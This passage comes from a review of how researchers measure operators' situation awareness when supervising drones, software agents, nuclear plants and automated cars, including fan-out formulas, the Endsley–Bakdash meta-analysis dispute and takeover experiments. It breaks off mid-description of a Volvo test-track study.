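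The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, trust or SA. Average SART scores were 27.25 with it and 27.40 without it. Individual scores ranged from 15 to 41, so with ten pilots only a large effect would have been detectable, and the team describe the study as exploratory. SART was also a poor choice for this comparison because it might have missed a real improvement, as it seems to have done in the helicopter experiment. A few probes about which drone was in trouble, and why the assistant recommended landing it, would have been a much better test of whether the pilots understood the situation.

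### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An operator who understands one drone perfectly may still lose track of four. Robotics researchers estimate how many similar vehicles a person can handle by calculating the fan-out:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance. Suppose each drone runs for 120 seconds on its own and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While one drone runs, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, is NT/IT + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7.

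If each drone takes up 20 of every 140 seconds of the operator's time, seven drones would keep the operator busy constantly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Four drones keep the operator below that limit, at 57 percent, and five put the operator just over it, at 71 percent.

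The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not realised that it needs attention, which they call waiting due to loss of SA. A vehicle waits, too, while the operator works out what to do about it, but they count this as part of the interaction time. The formula becomes

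FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

where WT is the waiting time from queues and lost SA. For the same drones, the results are as follows.

| Waiting per interaction | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120/20 + 1 | 7 |
| 10 s | 120/30 + 1 | 5 |
| 20 s | 120/40 + 1 | 4 |
| 40 s | 120/60 + 1 | 3 |

Twenty seconds of waiting reduces the number of machines one person can supervise from seven to four. The 40 seconds the operator took to notice the false label count as waiting caused by lost situational awareness, and the next 55 seconds, spent working out why the label was wrong, count as interaction.

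The formula seems to count some of the operator's time twice, because it treats a vehicle's waiting time as the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed anything wrong. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, and that time already counts as interaction with the other drone. Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as a cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

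Twelve people took part, most of whom had military and flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. They did this in two sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A more active version also predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

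Lost SA accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. In the harder session, predicted capacity was 36 to 67 percent lower when waiting times were included, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the version with the 30-second veto, which was most like the invented drone mission. Even with that version, operators left vehicles waiting because they had not noticed a problem.

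People who received suggestions about busy periods struggled most, becoming absorbed in perfecting the schedule and losing track of the drones. Each version had only three people, so this result could partly reflect who happened to be in the group, but it resembles the nuclear operators' difficulty with their extra displays.

These waiting times are useful because the simulator can record them without questioning the operator. However, Cummings and Mitchell counted time as lost SA whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. That would include a minute the operator spent silently thinking about the right drone, but leave out time when the operator was busy with one drone and unaware that another was flying into danger. An eye tracker or an occasional probe could help separate these cases.

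Fan-out estimates also depend heavily on the task. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe a study in which people could manage up to 16 missiles before their performance suffered. That is close to the 17 aircraft found in air traffic control, but other studies gave lower numbers for drones. The more a person has to do by hand, the fewer vehicles they can supervise. Sibley and colleagues add that most experiments on supervisory control keep people busy with six or seven tasks a minute, whereas many real missions have long quiet stretches. Limits measured in such experiments are therefore little guide to how many vehicles a person can supervise late in a long, uneventful search.

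Even an accurate fan-out estimate would not show that an operator has control. It is based on average times and an acceptable level of performance, which suits a search, where an idle drone only wastes time. But one late response is enough to allow a false strike. An operator with a single drone is far below any capacity limit, but will still miss a ninety-second deadline if they take ninety-five seconds. For decisions like this, researchers should report both the average and how often the combined waiting and interaction times exceed the time available.

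### Teams that include a machine

When one person has too many drones to supervise, the obvious response is to add people, but then the team's awareness matters as well as each person's. The National Academies use definitions from Endsley's work, in which team situational awareness (SA) is the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, and shared SA is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know. Salmon and colleagues use the term distributed SA for awareness they attribute to the whole system.

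When a researcher pauses the simulation, they can question the people but have to read the software's part from its data at that moment. For example, the simulation might stop thirty seconds after the false label appears.

| Fact | Software's data | Operator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 3 has left its lane | Correct | Correct |
| The vehicle is a truck carrying pipe | "Launcher" | "Launcher" |
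| The label has a probability of 58 percent | Correct | Doesn't know |
| There is a farm beside the road | Missing, but on the planners' map | Doesn't know |
| Coordinates go out in 60 seconds | Correct | "120 seconds" |

To score team SA, the researcher lists what each member needs. The operator needs all five facts to judge whether to cancel, and has one. The software needs the drone's position, the vehicle's identity and the time of transmission, and has two of the three correct. Averaging these scores would make the team look better informed than the only member who can cancel. By Endsley's definition, having the probability in the software's data doesn't improve team SA if the operator needs it and doesn't have it.

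Shared SA covers only the three facts that the operator and the software both need. The operator's answers match the software's data on two of them, but one of those matches is the false label. Scoring agreement alone would give the operator credit for copying the software's mistake. Agreement between two people is some evidence that they are right if they identified a vehicle independently, but not if one of them read the answer off the other's screen. A researcher should therefore count only answers that match the software's data and are correct, which gives a score of one out of three.

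To measure distributed SA, the researcher counts the facts held anywhere in the system and checks which reached the operator. Here the system held four of the five facts, but only one reached the operator. Showing the probability on the screen and linking the planners' map to the drone's display would give the operator two more. The system's score of four out of five is a poor measure of control, because the person with the cancel key knew only one of the facts.

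Scoring a machine's awareness raises problems that don't arise with people. A researcher can check whether the software has the drone's position right, but it is unclear what it would mean for the software to comprehend that position. The National Academies use "AI self-awareness" only for a system's ability to track its own performance and limits, and say that the term doesn't imply consciousness. On that definition, a researcher could test a system's self-awareness by checking whether the labels it gives a 58 percent probability are right about 58 percent of the time.

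The Academies consider the existing measures of team and shared SA good enough to apply to teams of people and AI, but they found large gaps in the research. Among other things, they called for better ways to improve people's awareness of AI systems, and for studies of how much awareness people and AI need to share for different tasks. Until researchers know how much is needed, they can't tell whether a score of one out of three is good enough. The Academies also asked whether software that tracks its operator's state improves the team's performance, and whether software that tracks its own limits can hand tasks back more smoothly.

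When several people supervise several drones, coordination also takes time. Sibley and colleagues expect future operators to share vehicles and pass them to each other during a mission. They cite research in which teams with flexible roles coped better with unplanned events but spent more time coordinating. A drone has to wait while its two possible supervisors work out who should deal with it, even if neither has lost SA.

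In *Team Metrics*, Van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that militaries need to reconsider how they assess and maintain meaningful human control as they replace a single chain from sensor to weapon with a web of many sensors and weapons. The researchers, from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, call for distributed metrics of teaming, coordination and readiness that cover both people and machines, partly to ensure adequate oversight of autonomous systems. To measure readiness in the drone team, an assessor could put the six questions about the machine to a colleague who is about to take over the third drone. To measure coordination, the assessor could record how long the drone goes without anyone clearly responsible for it.

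### Supervising software agents

Some of the agents in these experiments had no body or vehicle and only recommended plans. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a further study of such advice, found that a more transparent display helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and made their correct decisions faster. Telling people how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy. The confidence information came in only two grades, "somewhat" and "highly" confident, so a number might work better. Still, a designer should not assume that displaying the missing 58 percent would be enough to save the pipe truck.

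In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated recommendations from the information behind them in a task where people managed uninhabited vehicles. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most when there was none. Perhaps people find it easier to check a proposed answer than to assemble one from the same facts.

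Both studies measured decisions, workload and trust, not SA. Designers ultimately want better decisions, but these don't show whether people understood the automation. A display might help people choose the right plan simply by putting two numbers side by side, which would not prepare them for a failure that the numbers didn't reflect.

Probes could fill this gap for software agents that carry out long computer tasks, such as changing a program or managing a company's orders. A researcher could pause the agent and ask the supervisor which files it has changed, why it deleted one of them, whether it has permission to send messages outside the company and what it will do next. The researcher could check most of the answers against the agent's log, and pausing the agent would usually be far safer than halting a moving vehicle.

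Fan-out is harder to apply to agents than to drones. A drone that leaves its lane shows up on a map, but an agent may misread its instructions in the fifth minute and keep working until the end of the hour, producing work that looks fine. Its neglect time was five minutes, but the supervisor could learn this only by checking the work. The other fifty-five minutes would count as waiting caused by lost SA, which a log of the supervisor's keystrokes would not show.

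## How well awareness scores predict performance

Researchers have compared awareness scores with performance hundreds of times, but they disagree about how strongly the two are related. Endsley's meta-analysis gives average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A group led by US Army researchers used many of the same papers and got an average of 0.29. Most of the difference comes from which results each side included.

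### What each side averaged

Endsley's meta-analysis covers 243 studies, but its findings on prediction come from only 46 papers. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) explain how Endsley scored these papers in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Most of the papers reported several correlations, because researchers had compared more than one awareness score with more than one kind of performance. A paper got a full point if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, half a point if its best result was marginal (a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10), and zero otherwise. A paper with one significant positive correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as one with ten.

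Endsley averaged only the significant and marginal correlations, even when a paper reported the others in full. Suppose a study of 24 drone operators finds six correlations between awareness and performance: 0.45, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05. Their average is 0.15. Under Endsley's method, the study gets a full point for prediction and contributes 0.45 to the average, because only the first result is significant.

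Endsley used significance tests to decide which results were relevant, reasoning that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures" and that most studies measure only a few aspects of performance. That premise is sensible, since knowing a drone's fuel level wouldn't be expected to help an operator spot a false label. But Bakdash and colleagues call the method circular, because a result that counted against the hypothesis would be left out for that very reason.

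Of the 46 papers, 38 were usable, and they reported 241 correlations. Keeping only the statistically significant correlations would discard 124 of these, slightly more than half. The average of all 241, adjusted for papers that supplied several results, was 0.29. The two sets of papers are not identical, so a little of the gap between 0.29 and 0.46 may have causes other than filtering.

Bakdash and colleagues also estimate that 92 percent of the correlations are below 0.46. That percentage looks too high, because if the true correlations follow a normal curve with the spread they report, about 80 percent are below 0.46. By either estimate, 0.46 is higher than a typical result.

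### How the filter raises the average

Half of the papers had 24 participants or fewer. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test for a positive relationship, and about 0.27 to count as marginal. A study of that size could therefore never contribute less than 0.27 to Endsley's average, however weak the true relationship. With ten participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.55 to be significant, so the smallest studies contribute some of the largest correlations.

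The points system also makes it easy for a study to count as showing prediction. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 percent chance of finding it significant. The typical paper reported three correlations for each measure of awareness. The chance that none of the three is significant is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 21 percent, so the chance that at least one is significant is 79 percent. Counting marginal results raises this to about 90 percent. Endsley's finding that 89 percent of studies showed prediction is therefore roughly what we would expect from testing a modest correlation three times. This calculation assumes the three results are independent, but they come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the chance somewhat.

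The table below extends the calculation to other true correlations, again with 24 participants and three independent attempts.

| True correlation | Chance of at least one significant result | Average of the significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.42 |
| 0.29 | 79% | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.55 |

The last column is nearly the same whether the true correlation is zero or 0.29, so an average of about 0.46 barely helps distinguish a modest relationship from none. The middle column is more useful, because 89 percent is far above the 14 percent expected by chance. Endsley's evidence shows that awareness scores have some relationship with performance, but greatly overstates its size.

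Filtering also makes the average look precise. Endsley's confidence interval for SAGAT is only 0.43 to 0.49, partly because the filter had already removed the weak and negative results. SAGAT's small lead over SPAM does not mean much either. Bakdash and colleagues found that including every result changed SPAM's average less than SAGAT's, so the lead could come from the filter. The highest average, 0.53, was for questions asked only at the end of a trial. These questions may have a real advantage, but smaller samples could produce the same number.

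Endsley used the same at-least-one rule for sensitivity, so those high percentages call for similar caution.

### Weaknesses in the papers themselves

Errors in published papers also affect any average of their results. Ten of the 38 papers, which supplied 79 of the correlations, treated repeated measurements of the same people as if each came from a different person. One reported a correlation of 0.32 among ten participants as significant, using a test suited to 54 participants. The same mistake affects Endsley's freeze experiment with fighter pilots. Bakdash and colleagues kept these papers so they could compare their average with Endsley's, but they consider such results generally uninterpretable.

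Bakdash and colleagues also counted 139 "ghost results" in 14 papers, where researchers had clearly tested a relationship between awareness and performance but gave no figure for it or said only that it was not significant. If these averaged zero, a simple average of the 380 results would be about 0.18. They probably averaged somewhat more than zero, since a positive result in a small study can fall short of significance. Including them would still very likely pull the average below 0.29, as would including any studies that journals rejected because they found nothing.

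### Larger collections of studies

The same group also did a meta-analysis with its own literature search. The first version, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), found an average correlation of 0.24 between awareness and performance across 492 results. The published version, by Bakdash and five colleagues (2021), covers 678 results from 77 papers, twice as many papers as the first, and found nearly the same average, 0.26. The average for each of the ten awareness measures was around medium or lower, so the limited correlation with performance isn't specific to SAGAT.

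The correlations varied widely between studies. Bakdash and colleagues give a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual results. A confidence interval would be much narrower, because it reflects only the uncertainty about the average. Assuming a normal curve, about one in ten true correlations would be negative and about one in seven would reach 0.46. An employer therefore can't assume that the average applies to a particular drone station. The true correlation there might be zero, or it might be 0.5, which would make the test quite useful.

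A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan et al., 2026), also found that awareness was "moderately positively associated" with task performance. That description doesn't settle the size of the association. By the usual convention, in which 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large, researchers could call either 0.26 or 0.46 moderate. The meta-analysis combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, but only some of those results concern performance. The others relate awareness to seven factors that might influence it, such as the type of task.

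Moens and colleagues mention the objection to filtering but still recommend SAGAT as the best technique available. They acknowledge that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, but find it reassuring that those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different researchers. That is a good answer to the worry that one laboratory produced all the data, but it doesn't address the objection to filtering, because Endsley applied the filter afterwards to everyone's results.

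Moens and colleagues also cite a review of sports studies in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance. The review attributes this to athletes needing physical ability as well as awareness. This is plausible, and SAGAT should predict performance better for drone operators, whose job requires almost no physical skill. Surgical teams that scored higher on one observer-rating scale made fewer errors, but the findings for such scales were inconsistent overall.

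Gaze may sometimes predict performance better than questions do. Moens and colleagues report that in the studies where eye movements did not correlate with a direct measure of awareness, eye movements still correlated with ratings of performance, and much more strongly than the direct measure did. De Winter and colleagues' dial experiment had the same pattern, although its gaze score had a built-in advantage.

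### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Squaring the correlation between awareness scores and performance gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores account for. A correlation of 0.26 means they account for about 7 percent. The rest is related to things the scores don't capture, including chance.

It is easier to picture what this means for an employer. Suppose that 100 people apply to supervise drones and the employer hires the 50 with the highest SAGAT scores. If both scores follow a normal curve, the chance that someone in the top half on awareness is also in the top half on performance is

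1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.26 this comes to 58 percent. About 29 of the 50 people hired would be among the better performers, compared with 25 if the employer had picked names at random.

| Average correlation | Variance accounted for | Chance of being in the top half on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46, Endsley's figure for SAGAT | 21% | 65% |
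| 0.29, all results from 38 of the papers | 8% | 59% |
| 0.26, the larger meta-analysis | 7% | 58% |

A test that yields four extra good performers out of 50 may well be worth using, especially if mistakes are serious. But the score is a weak predictor of any one person's performance. Among operators whose awareness is one standard deviation above average, about 39 percent would still perform below average. Even with Endsley's higher figure, a good score would not prove that an operator can do the job.

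Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. The correlation of 0.26 compares different operators, so it can't show designers how much a better display would help. Operators with better awareness may also be more experienced or more intelligent, which could account for part of the correlation. A better display wouldn't give anyone more experience, so its effect could be smaller than the correlation suggests. The effect could also be much larger if every operator lacks the same crucial fact and the new display supplies it. Operators would hardly differ in their knowledge of that fact before the change, so the correlation wouldn't reflect its importance. A designer who wants to know whether showing the software's 58 percent probability prevents false strikes should count false strikes as well as correct answers.

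### Endsley's reply

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) give the most direct reply to the critics in a passage of *Human factors and ergonomics*, which responds to an article by de Winter and Eisma. That article cited both Bakdash papers to argue that human factors relies on invalid concepts. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They also accuse de Winter and Eisma of cherry-picking for leaving out Endsley's meta-analysis, and repeat its figures of 89 percent and 0.46. They do not answer the objection that these figures come from selected results.

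An average correlation can make awareness seem hardly to matter even when the relevant parts of it matter a good deal, because the average includes pairs of measures that have no logical link. Suppose a researcher asks drone operators five awareness questions and records how many false labels they cancel, how quickly they cancel them and how much of the road the drones search. That makes 15 correlations, but perhaps only three of them should exist, such as the one between doubting a label and cancelling it. If those three are 0.45 and the other twelve are zero, the average is 0.09.

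Averages like 0.26 and 0.29 could therefore underestimate how well the right question predicts the right kind of performance, by an amount that depends on how many irrelevant comparisons the papers contain. Bakdash and colleagues found that true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.11 within papers and 0.21 between papers, which means almost four-fifths of the variance was between papers. If irrelevant comparisons were the main reason for the weak averages, strong and weak correlations should often appear in the same paper. Differences in tasks, people and methods therefore seem to matter more than which question a researcher paired with which outcome.

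This evidence is incomplete because the 139 ghost results would probably have added weak correlations to papers that also reported strong ones. Also, some papers may have used only relevant questions and others only irrelevant ones. The defence could be partly right, but finding out how right requires deciding which comparisons are relevant before seeing the results.

### Noisy scores

Random errors in a test weaken its correlation with everything else. The standard formula is

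observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the awareness score × reliability of the performance score)

If the awareness score has a reliability of 0.5, close to what Fracker found for identification probes, and the performance score has a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.26 would imply a true correlation of about 0.41. This is 0.26 divided by 0.63, the square root of 0.5 × 0.8. The low average correlations would then be much weaker evidence against the idea that awareness matters.

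Researchers who study hiring and job performance routinely make this correction. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe how meta-analysis methods that correct for measurement error as well as sampling error changed theory and practice in that field. Applying them here would require reliability figures for each measure, which are scarce, so the 0.41 above is only an illustration. If SAGAT's reliability were 0.7, the corrected figure would be 0.35.

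Noise doesn't justify using the filtered average, though. The same correction would raise Endsley's 0.46 to 0.73, so it would not close the gap between the two sides. Filtering also makes the effects of noise worse, because in small studies the significant results are often those that chance has inflated.

The corrected figure also applies only to a perfect test, which no employer has. Researchers should correct for noise if they want to know how closely awareness itself is related to performance. But an employer choosing who will supervise four drones has only the noisy score, so the uncorrected correlation is the right one for that decision.

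### One cause among several

In Endsley's theory, good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it, because performance can also depend on luck, slips and broken radio links.

This explains why the correlation is below 1, but not why it is as low as 0.26. If performance depended only on independent, equally important factors, a correlation of 0.26 would make awareness one of about fifteen. The noise-corrected correlation of 0.41 would make it one of about six. It is reasonable to call one factor in six important, but harder to justify calling one in fifteen "critical", as some accounts of situational awareness do.

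A factor can be necessary for good performance even when its correlation with performance is low. In each of two hypothetical groups of 100 operators, 60 percent of those who notice the false label cancel it in time, and none of those who miss it do.

| | Fresh operators | After forty quiet minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the false label | 95 | 50 |
| Noticed it and cancelled in time | 57 | 30 |
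| Missed the false label | 5 | 50 |
| Missed it and cancelled in time | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between noticing and cancelling | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Awareness is equally necessary in both groups, but the correlation is much lower among the fresh operators because nearly all of them noticed the label, and something that hardly varies can't explain differences between people. An experiment that gives alert volunteers a short task may therefore find a weak correlation even if awareness is essential, while a study of tired supervisors could find a strong one. Such differences might explain some of the wide range of correlations that Bakdash and colleagues found. Negative correlations would be harder to explain this way, unless the questions were about things that distracted people from the task.

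The example supports the idea that awareness is necessary for control, but it doesn't make a good awareness score any more reassuring. Of the 43 fresh operators who failed to cancel in time, 38 had noticed the label and would have passed a perfect test of whether they noticed it.

### Could the claim fail a test?

Bakdash and colleagues argue that a theory becomes unfalsifiable if researchers can test it only by selecting the results that support it. Endsley's scoring comes close to this. Even if awareness were unrelated to performance, a researcher who calculated ten independent correlations would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant positive result, or 65 percent if marginal results counted. The researcher could then say that the successful correlation was the relevant one.

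The theory doesn't require this method. Each of the three defences can be tested if researchers commit to its predictions beforehand. In the drone study, they could predict that doubting the label should correlate with correct cancellations, that knowing when the coordinates go out should correlate with faster cancellations, and that knowing the fuel levels should correlate with neither. They would then report all 15 correlations. If the pairs they expected to correlate did so no more strongly than the rest, the argument from relevance would fail for this task.

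If measurement noise weakens the correlation between awareness scores and performance, a longer and more reliable test should correlate more strongly with performance. If doubling the number of questions raised the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67, an observed correlation of 0.26 should rise to about 0.30. An increase that small would be hard to detect in one study, but a meta-analysis could test whether studies with more questions find stronger correlations. If awareness is essential but usually present, its correlation with performance should rise as lapses become more common, for instance towards the end of a long shift.

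These tests need more people than researchers have usually recruited. A study needs about 90 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 with a one-tailed test, and about 28 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.46. If the lower estimate is right, a researcher who planned a study around Endsley's average would recruit fewer than a third of the people needed and would probably find no significant correlation.

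## Experiments on failures and handovers with seconds to act

An average correlation between awareness and performance covers many tasks in which a slow response does little harm. A supervisor who has to stop a machine may have only one attempt and limited time to make it.

### The time budget

An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

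In the drone case, the operator has 90 seconds to stop the drone. An operator who took 40 seconds to notice the false label, 30 to understand the mistake, 10 to decide and 3 to press the cancel key would stop it with 7 seconds left.

Good awareness mainly shortens the time operators take to notice and understand what is happening, and how much that helps depends on the deadline. Suppose well-informed operators need 40 seconds in total on average, poorly informed ones need 80, and the times in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 seconds.

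| Time budget | Well-informed operators who succeed | Poorly informed operators who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 5% | 0% |
| 60 s | 91% | 9% |
| 120 s | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Awareness makes a large difference with a 60-second deadline and hardly any with the shorter and longer ones. A study may therefore find a weak relationship between awareness and recovery because its deadline was too short or too long, and its result may not apply to a job with a different deadline.

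### Conditions and individuals

Researchers often treat two claims as one. The first is that conditions which lower people's average awareness, such as heavy automation, also make them recover from failures less often. The second is that an operator's own awareness score before a failure predicts whether that operator will recover. These invented figures for 200 operators show how conditions can affect recovery even when individual scores don't predict it.

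| Automation | Awareness score | Operators | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | High | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Light | Low | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Heavy | High | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Heavy | Low | 60 | 36 (60%) |

Operators using heavy automation score lower and recover less often, but within each kind of automation, high and low scorers recover equally often. This could happen if automation left people both less aware and out of practice, but only the lack of practice caused the failures. A researcher who pooled all 200 operators would find that 80 percent of high scorers recovered but only 68 percent of low scorers did, and might wrongly conclude that the score predicts recovery.

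Designers need evidence about conditions to decide how much to automate. There is much less evidence about individuals, which is needed to tell whether a particular operator is ready to step in.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine work and reduces workload, but makes performance worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them published in 2014.

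For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and compared that ranking with the ranking of their results. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (average tau 0.51), but also with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand after a breakdown (−0.34) and with lower SA (−0.29). In one of the experiments, which Endsley and Kiris published in 1995, both SA and manual recovery got worse as automation increased, and an intermediate level seemed the best compromise.

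The result for SA is less solid than the one for routine performance. Of the 11 experiments with SA data, five pointed to a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. The average effect was just significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049). The meta-analysis also counted some errors, such as failing to notice that the automation had made a mistake, as signs of lost SA. Loss of SA is therefore a poor explanation for bad responses to failures, because in some experiments those responses were the evidence for the loss.

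The effect looked much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only provides information with automation that also chooses an action. The average tau for manual recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six seem to have measured manual recovery, so the figure only justifies further research.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Crews used a computerised procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, with either no automation or one of three degrees of it. During the work, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and they did better on the researchers' measure of SA. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded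 that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues rightly object that the valve failed, not the automation. A working procedure system should help a crew handle a stuck valve, just as working drone software might help an operator handle a failing engine. An experiment on what happens when people have depended too much on the procedure system would need the system to give a wrong recommendation or suddenly stop working.

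They also object to the measure of situational awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important plant readings were at that moment. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure therefore partly tests general knowledge of the plant, which automation would hardly reduce in a single session.

The sample was small too, with eight crews in each condition. With only eight pairs of scores to compare, a true difference has to be more than a standard deviation to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off that the model predicts.

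Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues want these self-ratings to count for more. This objection is weaker than the others because self-ratings often disagree with probe scores, and operators who have heard about the dangers of automation may report problems because they expect them.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The older experiments are probably the better guide for the drone operator, whose problem is a mistake by the software, even though their participants were students. The nuclear experiment is more relevant when the automation keeps working and something else goes wrong.

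Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the job. Wickens and colleagues accept that an experiment on planning drone routes conflicted with it. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that performance in a complex control environment varied least between people at the highest level of automation, and that more automation reduced workload even during disruptions. Automation may lower awareness only when it takes over tasks that people have to think about, an explanation that Linkov and Vanžura cite from research on semi-autonomous vehicles. If so, automatic steering might reduce an experienced driver's awareness only slightly, while automatic labelling would reduce a drone operator's much more.

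### Handovers with a warning

A car with Level 3 automation drives itself under certain conditions, lets the driver do something else, and signals the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The driver may know almost nothing about the traffic at that moment and has to build up awareness within the time allowed for the takeover.

In the simulator experiment by Araluce and colleagues, the car requested a takeover when it was five seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. Drivers then had 4.5 seconds to look around before the car gave them control. Unless the car had slowed down during that time, they would have about half a second to avoid a collision, so even a fully aware driver might fail. If a driver did not look at the road during the transition, the car made an emergency stop instead. This is a sensible use of gaze data, because someone who has not looked at the road is almost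 certainly not ready, although looking at the road does not guarantee that a driver is ready.

Linkov and Vanžura cite an experiment in which the sound of an incoming text message lowered drivers' SA for the next 10 to 30 seconds. If a message arrived just before a request to take over within five seconds, the distraction could last for the whole handover.

Automation may also impair the action itself. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead more often than drivers who steered themselves. But after they took over, they drove less steadily and came closer in time to a collision. An SA score might not reveal this, because a driver can know what is happening and still need a moment to regain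 a feel for the steering.

### Predicting takeovers from the five seconds before

Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used drivers' eye movements in the five seconds before a takeover request to try to predict how quickly they would respond. This is close to the evidence a monitoring system would need, because the eye movements are measured before the event and the prediction is for an individual driver.

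Forty-two people each completed four trials in a Level 3 driving simulator at 100 kilometres an hour. While the car drove, they watched entertainment videos and answered questions, or read the news and sent messages. The car asked them to take over for an exit ramp five seconds, or 139 metres, ahead in half of the trials, and when nothing lay ahead in the other half. The team excluded incomplete or faulty recordings, which left 108 of the 168 trials and 27 of the 42 people.

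The researchers combined pupil area and the average durations of saccades and fixations into what they call an SA-related score. A formula weighted the three measures at 36, 33 and 31 percent, based on how much each varied and how little it overlapped with the others. These weights do not depend on what the drivers knew. The researchers assumed that large pupils and long fixations meant poor awareness, and they did not compare the score with answers to probes. They acknowledge that the score is not a direct measure of SA.

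The drivers also spent those five seconds on another task, so the score probably reflects how they watched a video or read a message. All three eye measures differed significantly between the entertainment and work tasks, but reaction time did not.

People with higher scores pressed the takeover button sooner. Wan and colleagues report that this association was statistically significant but do not give its size. They then trained seven machine-learning models to sort reaction times into categories, using the score, the driver's characteristics, the task and the takeover scenario. The best model was right 82 percent of the time. The test set was a fifth of the 108 trials, so that is about 18 correct answers out of 22. The second-best model got 16. The team split the trials at random, so the models were tested on new trials from the same people they had been trained on, as in Smith and colleagues'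 study.

The score accounted for 29 percent of the model's predictive contribution, the largest share. This share measures how much the model used the score, not how much of the variation in reaction time the score explained. The takeover scenario accounted for 18 percent even though it had no significant effect on reaction time.

Reaction time here ended when the driver pressed a button. A driver could press it at once out of habit, before looking up to find out what was wrong or deciding what to do, so this measure covers only a small part of the time that counts. Wan and colleagues point out that a quick response does not guarantee safe control, and suggest adding measures such as braking force and how far the car strays from its lane. Their experiment could not have shown whether drivers avoided a hazard, because neither scenario contained one.

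Wan and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment by Vlakveld and others, in which drivers had better SA when they had more time to take over. This suggests that making the request earlier, whenever the car can predict that it will reach its limits, is a simpler way to improve handovers than estimating awareness from drivers' pupils.

### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

An automated system that does not detect its own failure cannot alert its supervisor to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied this situation with 106 drivers on a test track. All the drivers worked for Volvo Cars, but none developed automated driving systems. Each supervised a car that followed another car along a rural road at up to 70 kilometres an hour. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full rubbish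 bag or an inflatable dummy car.

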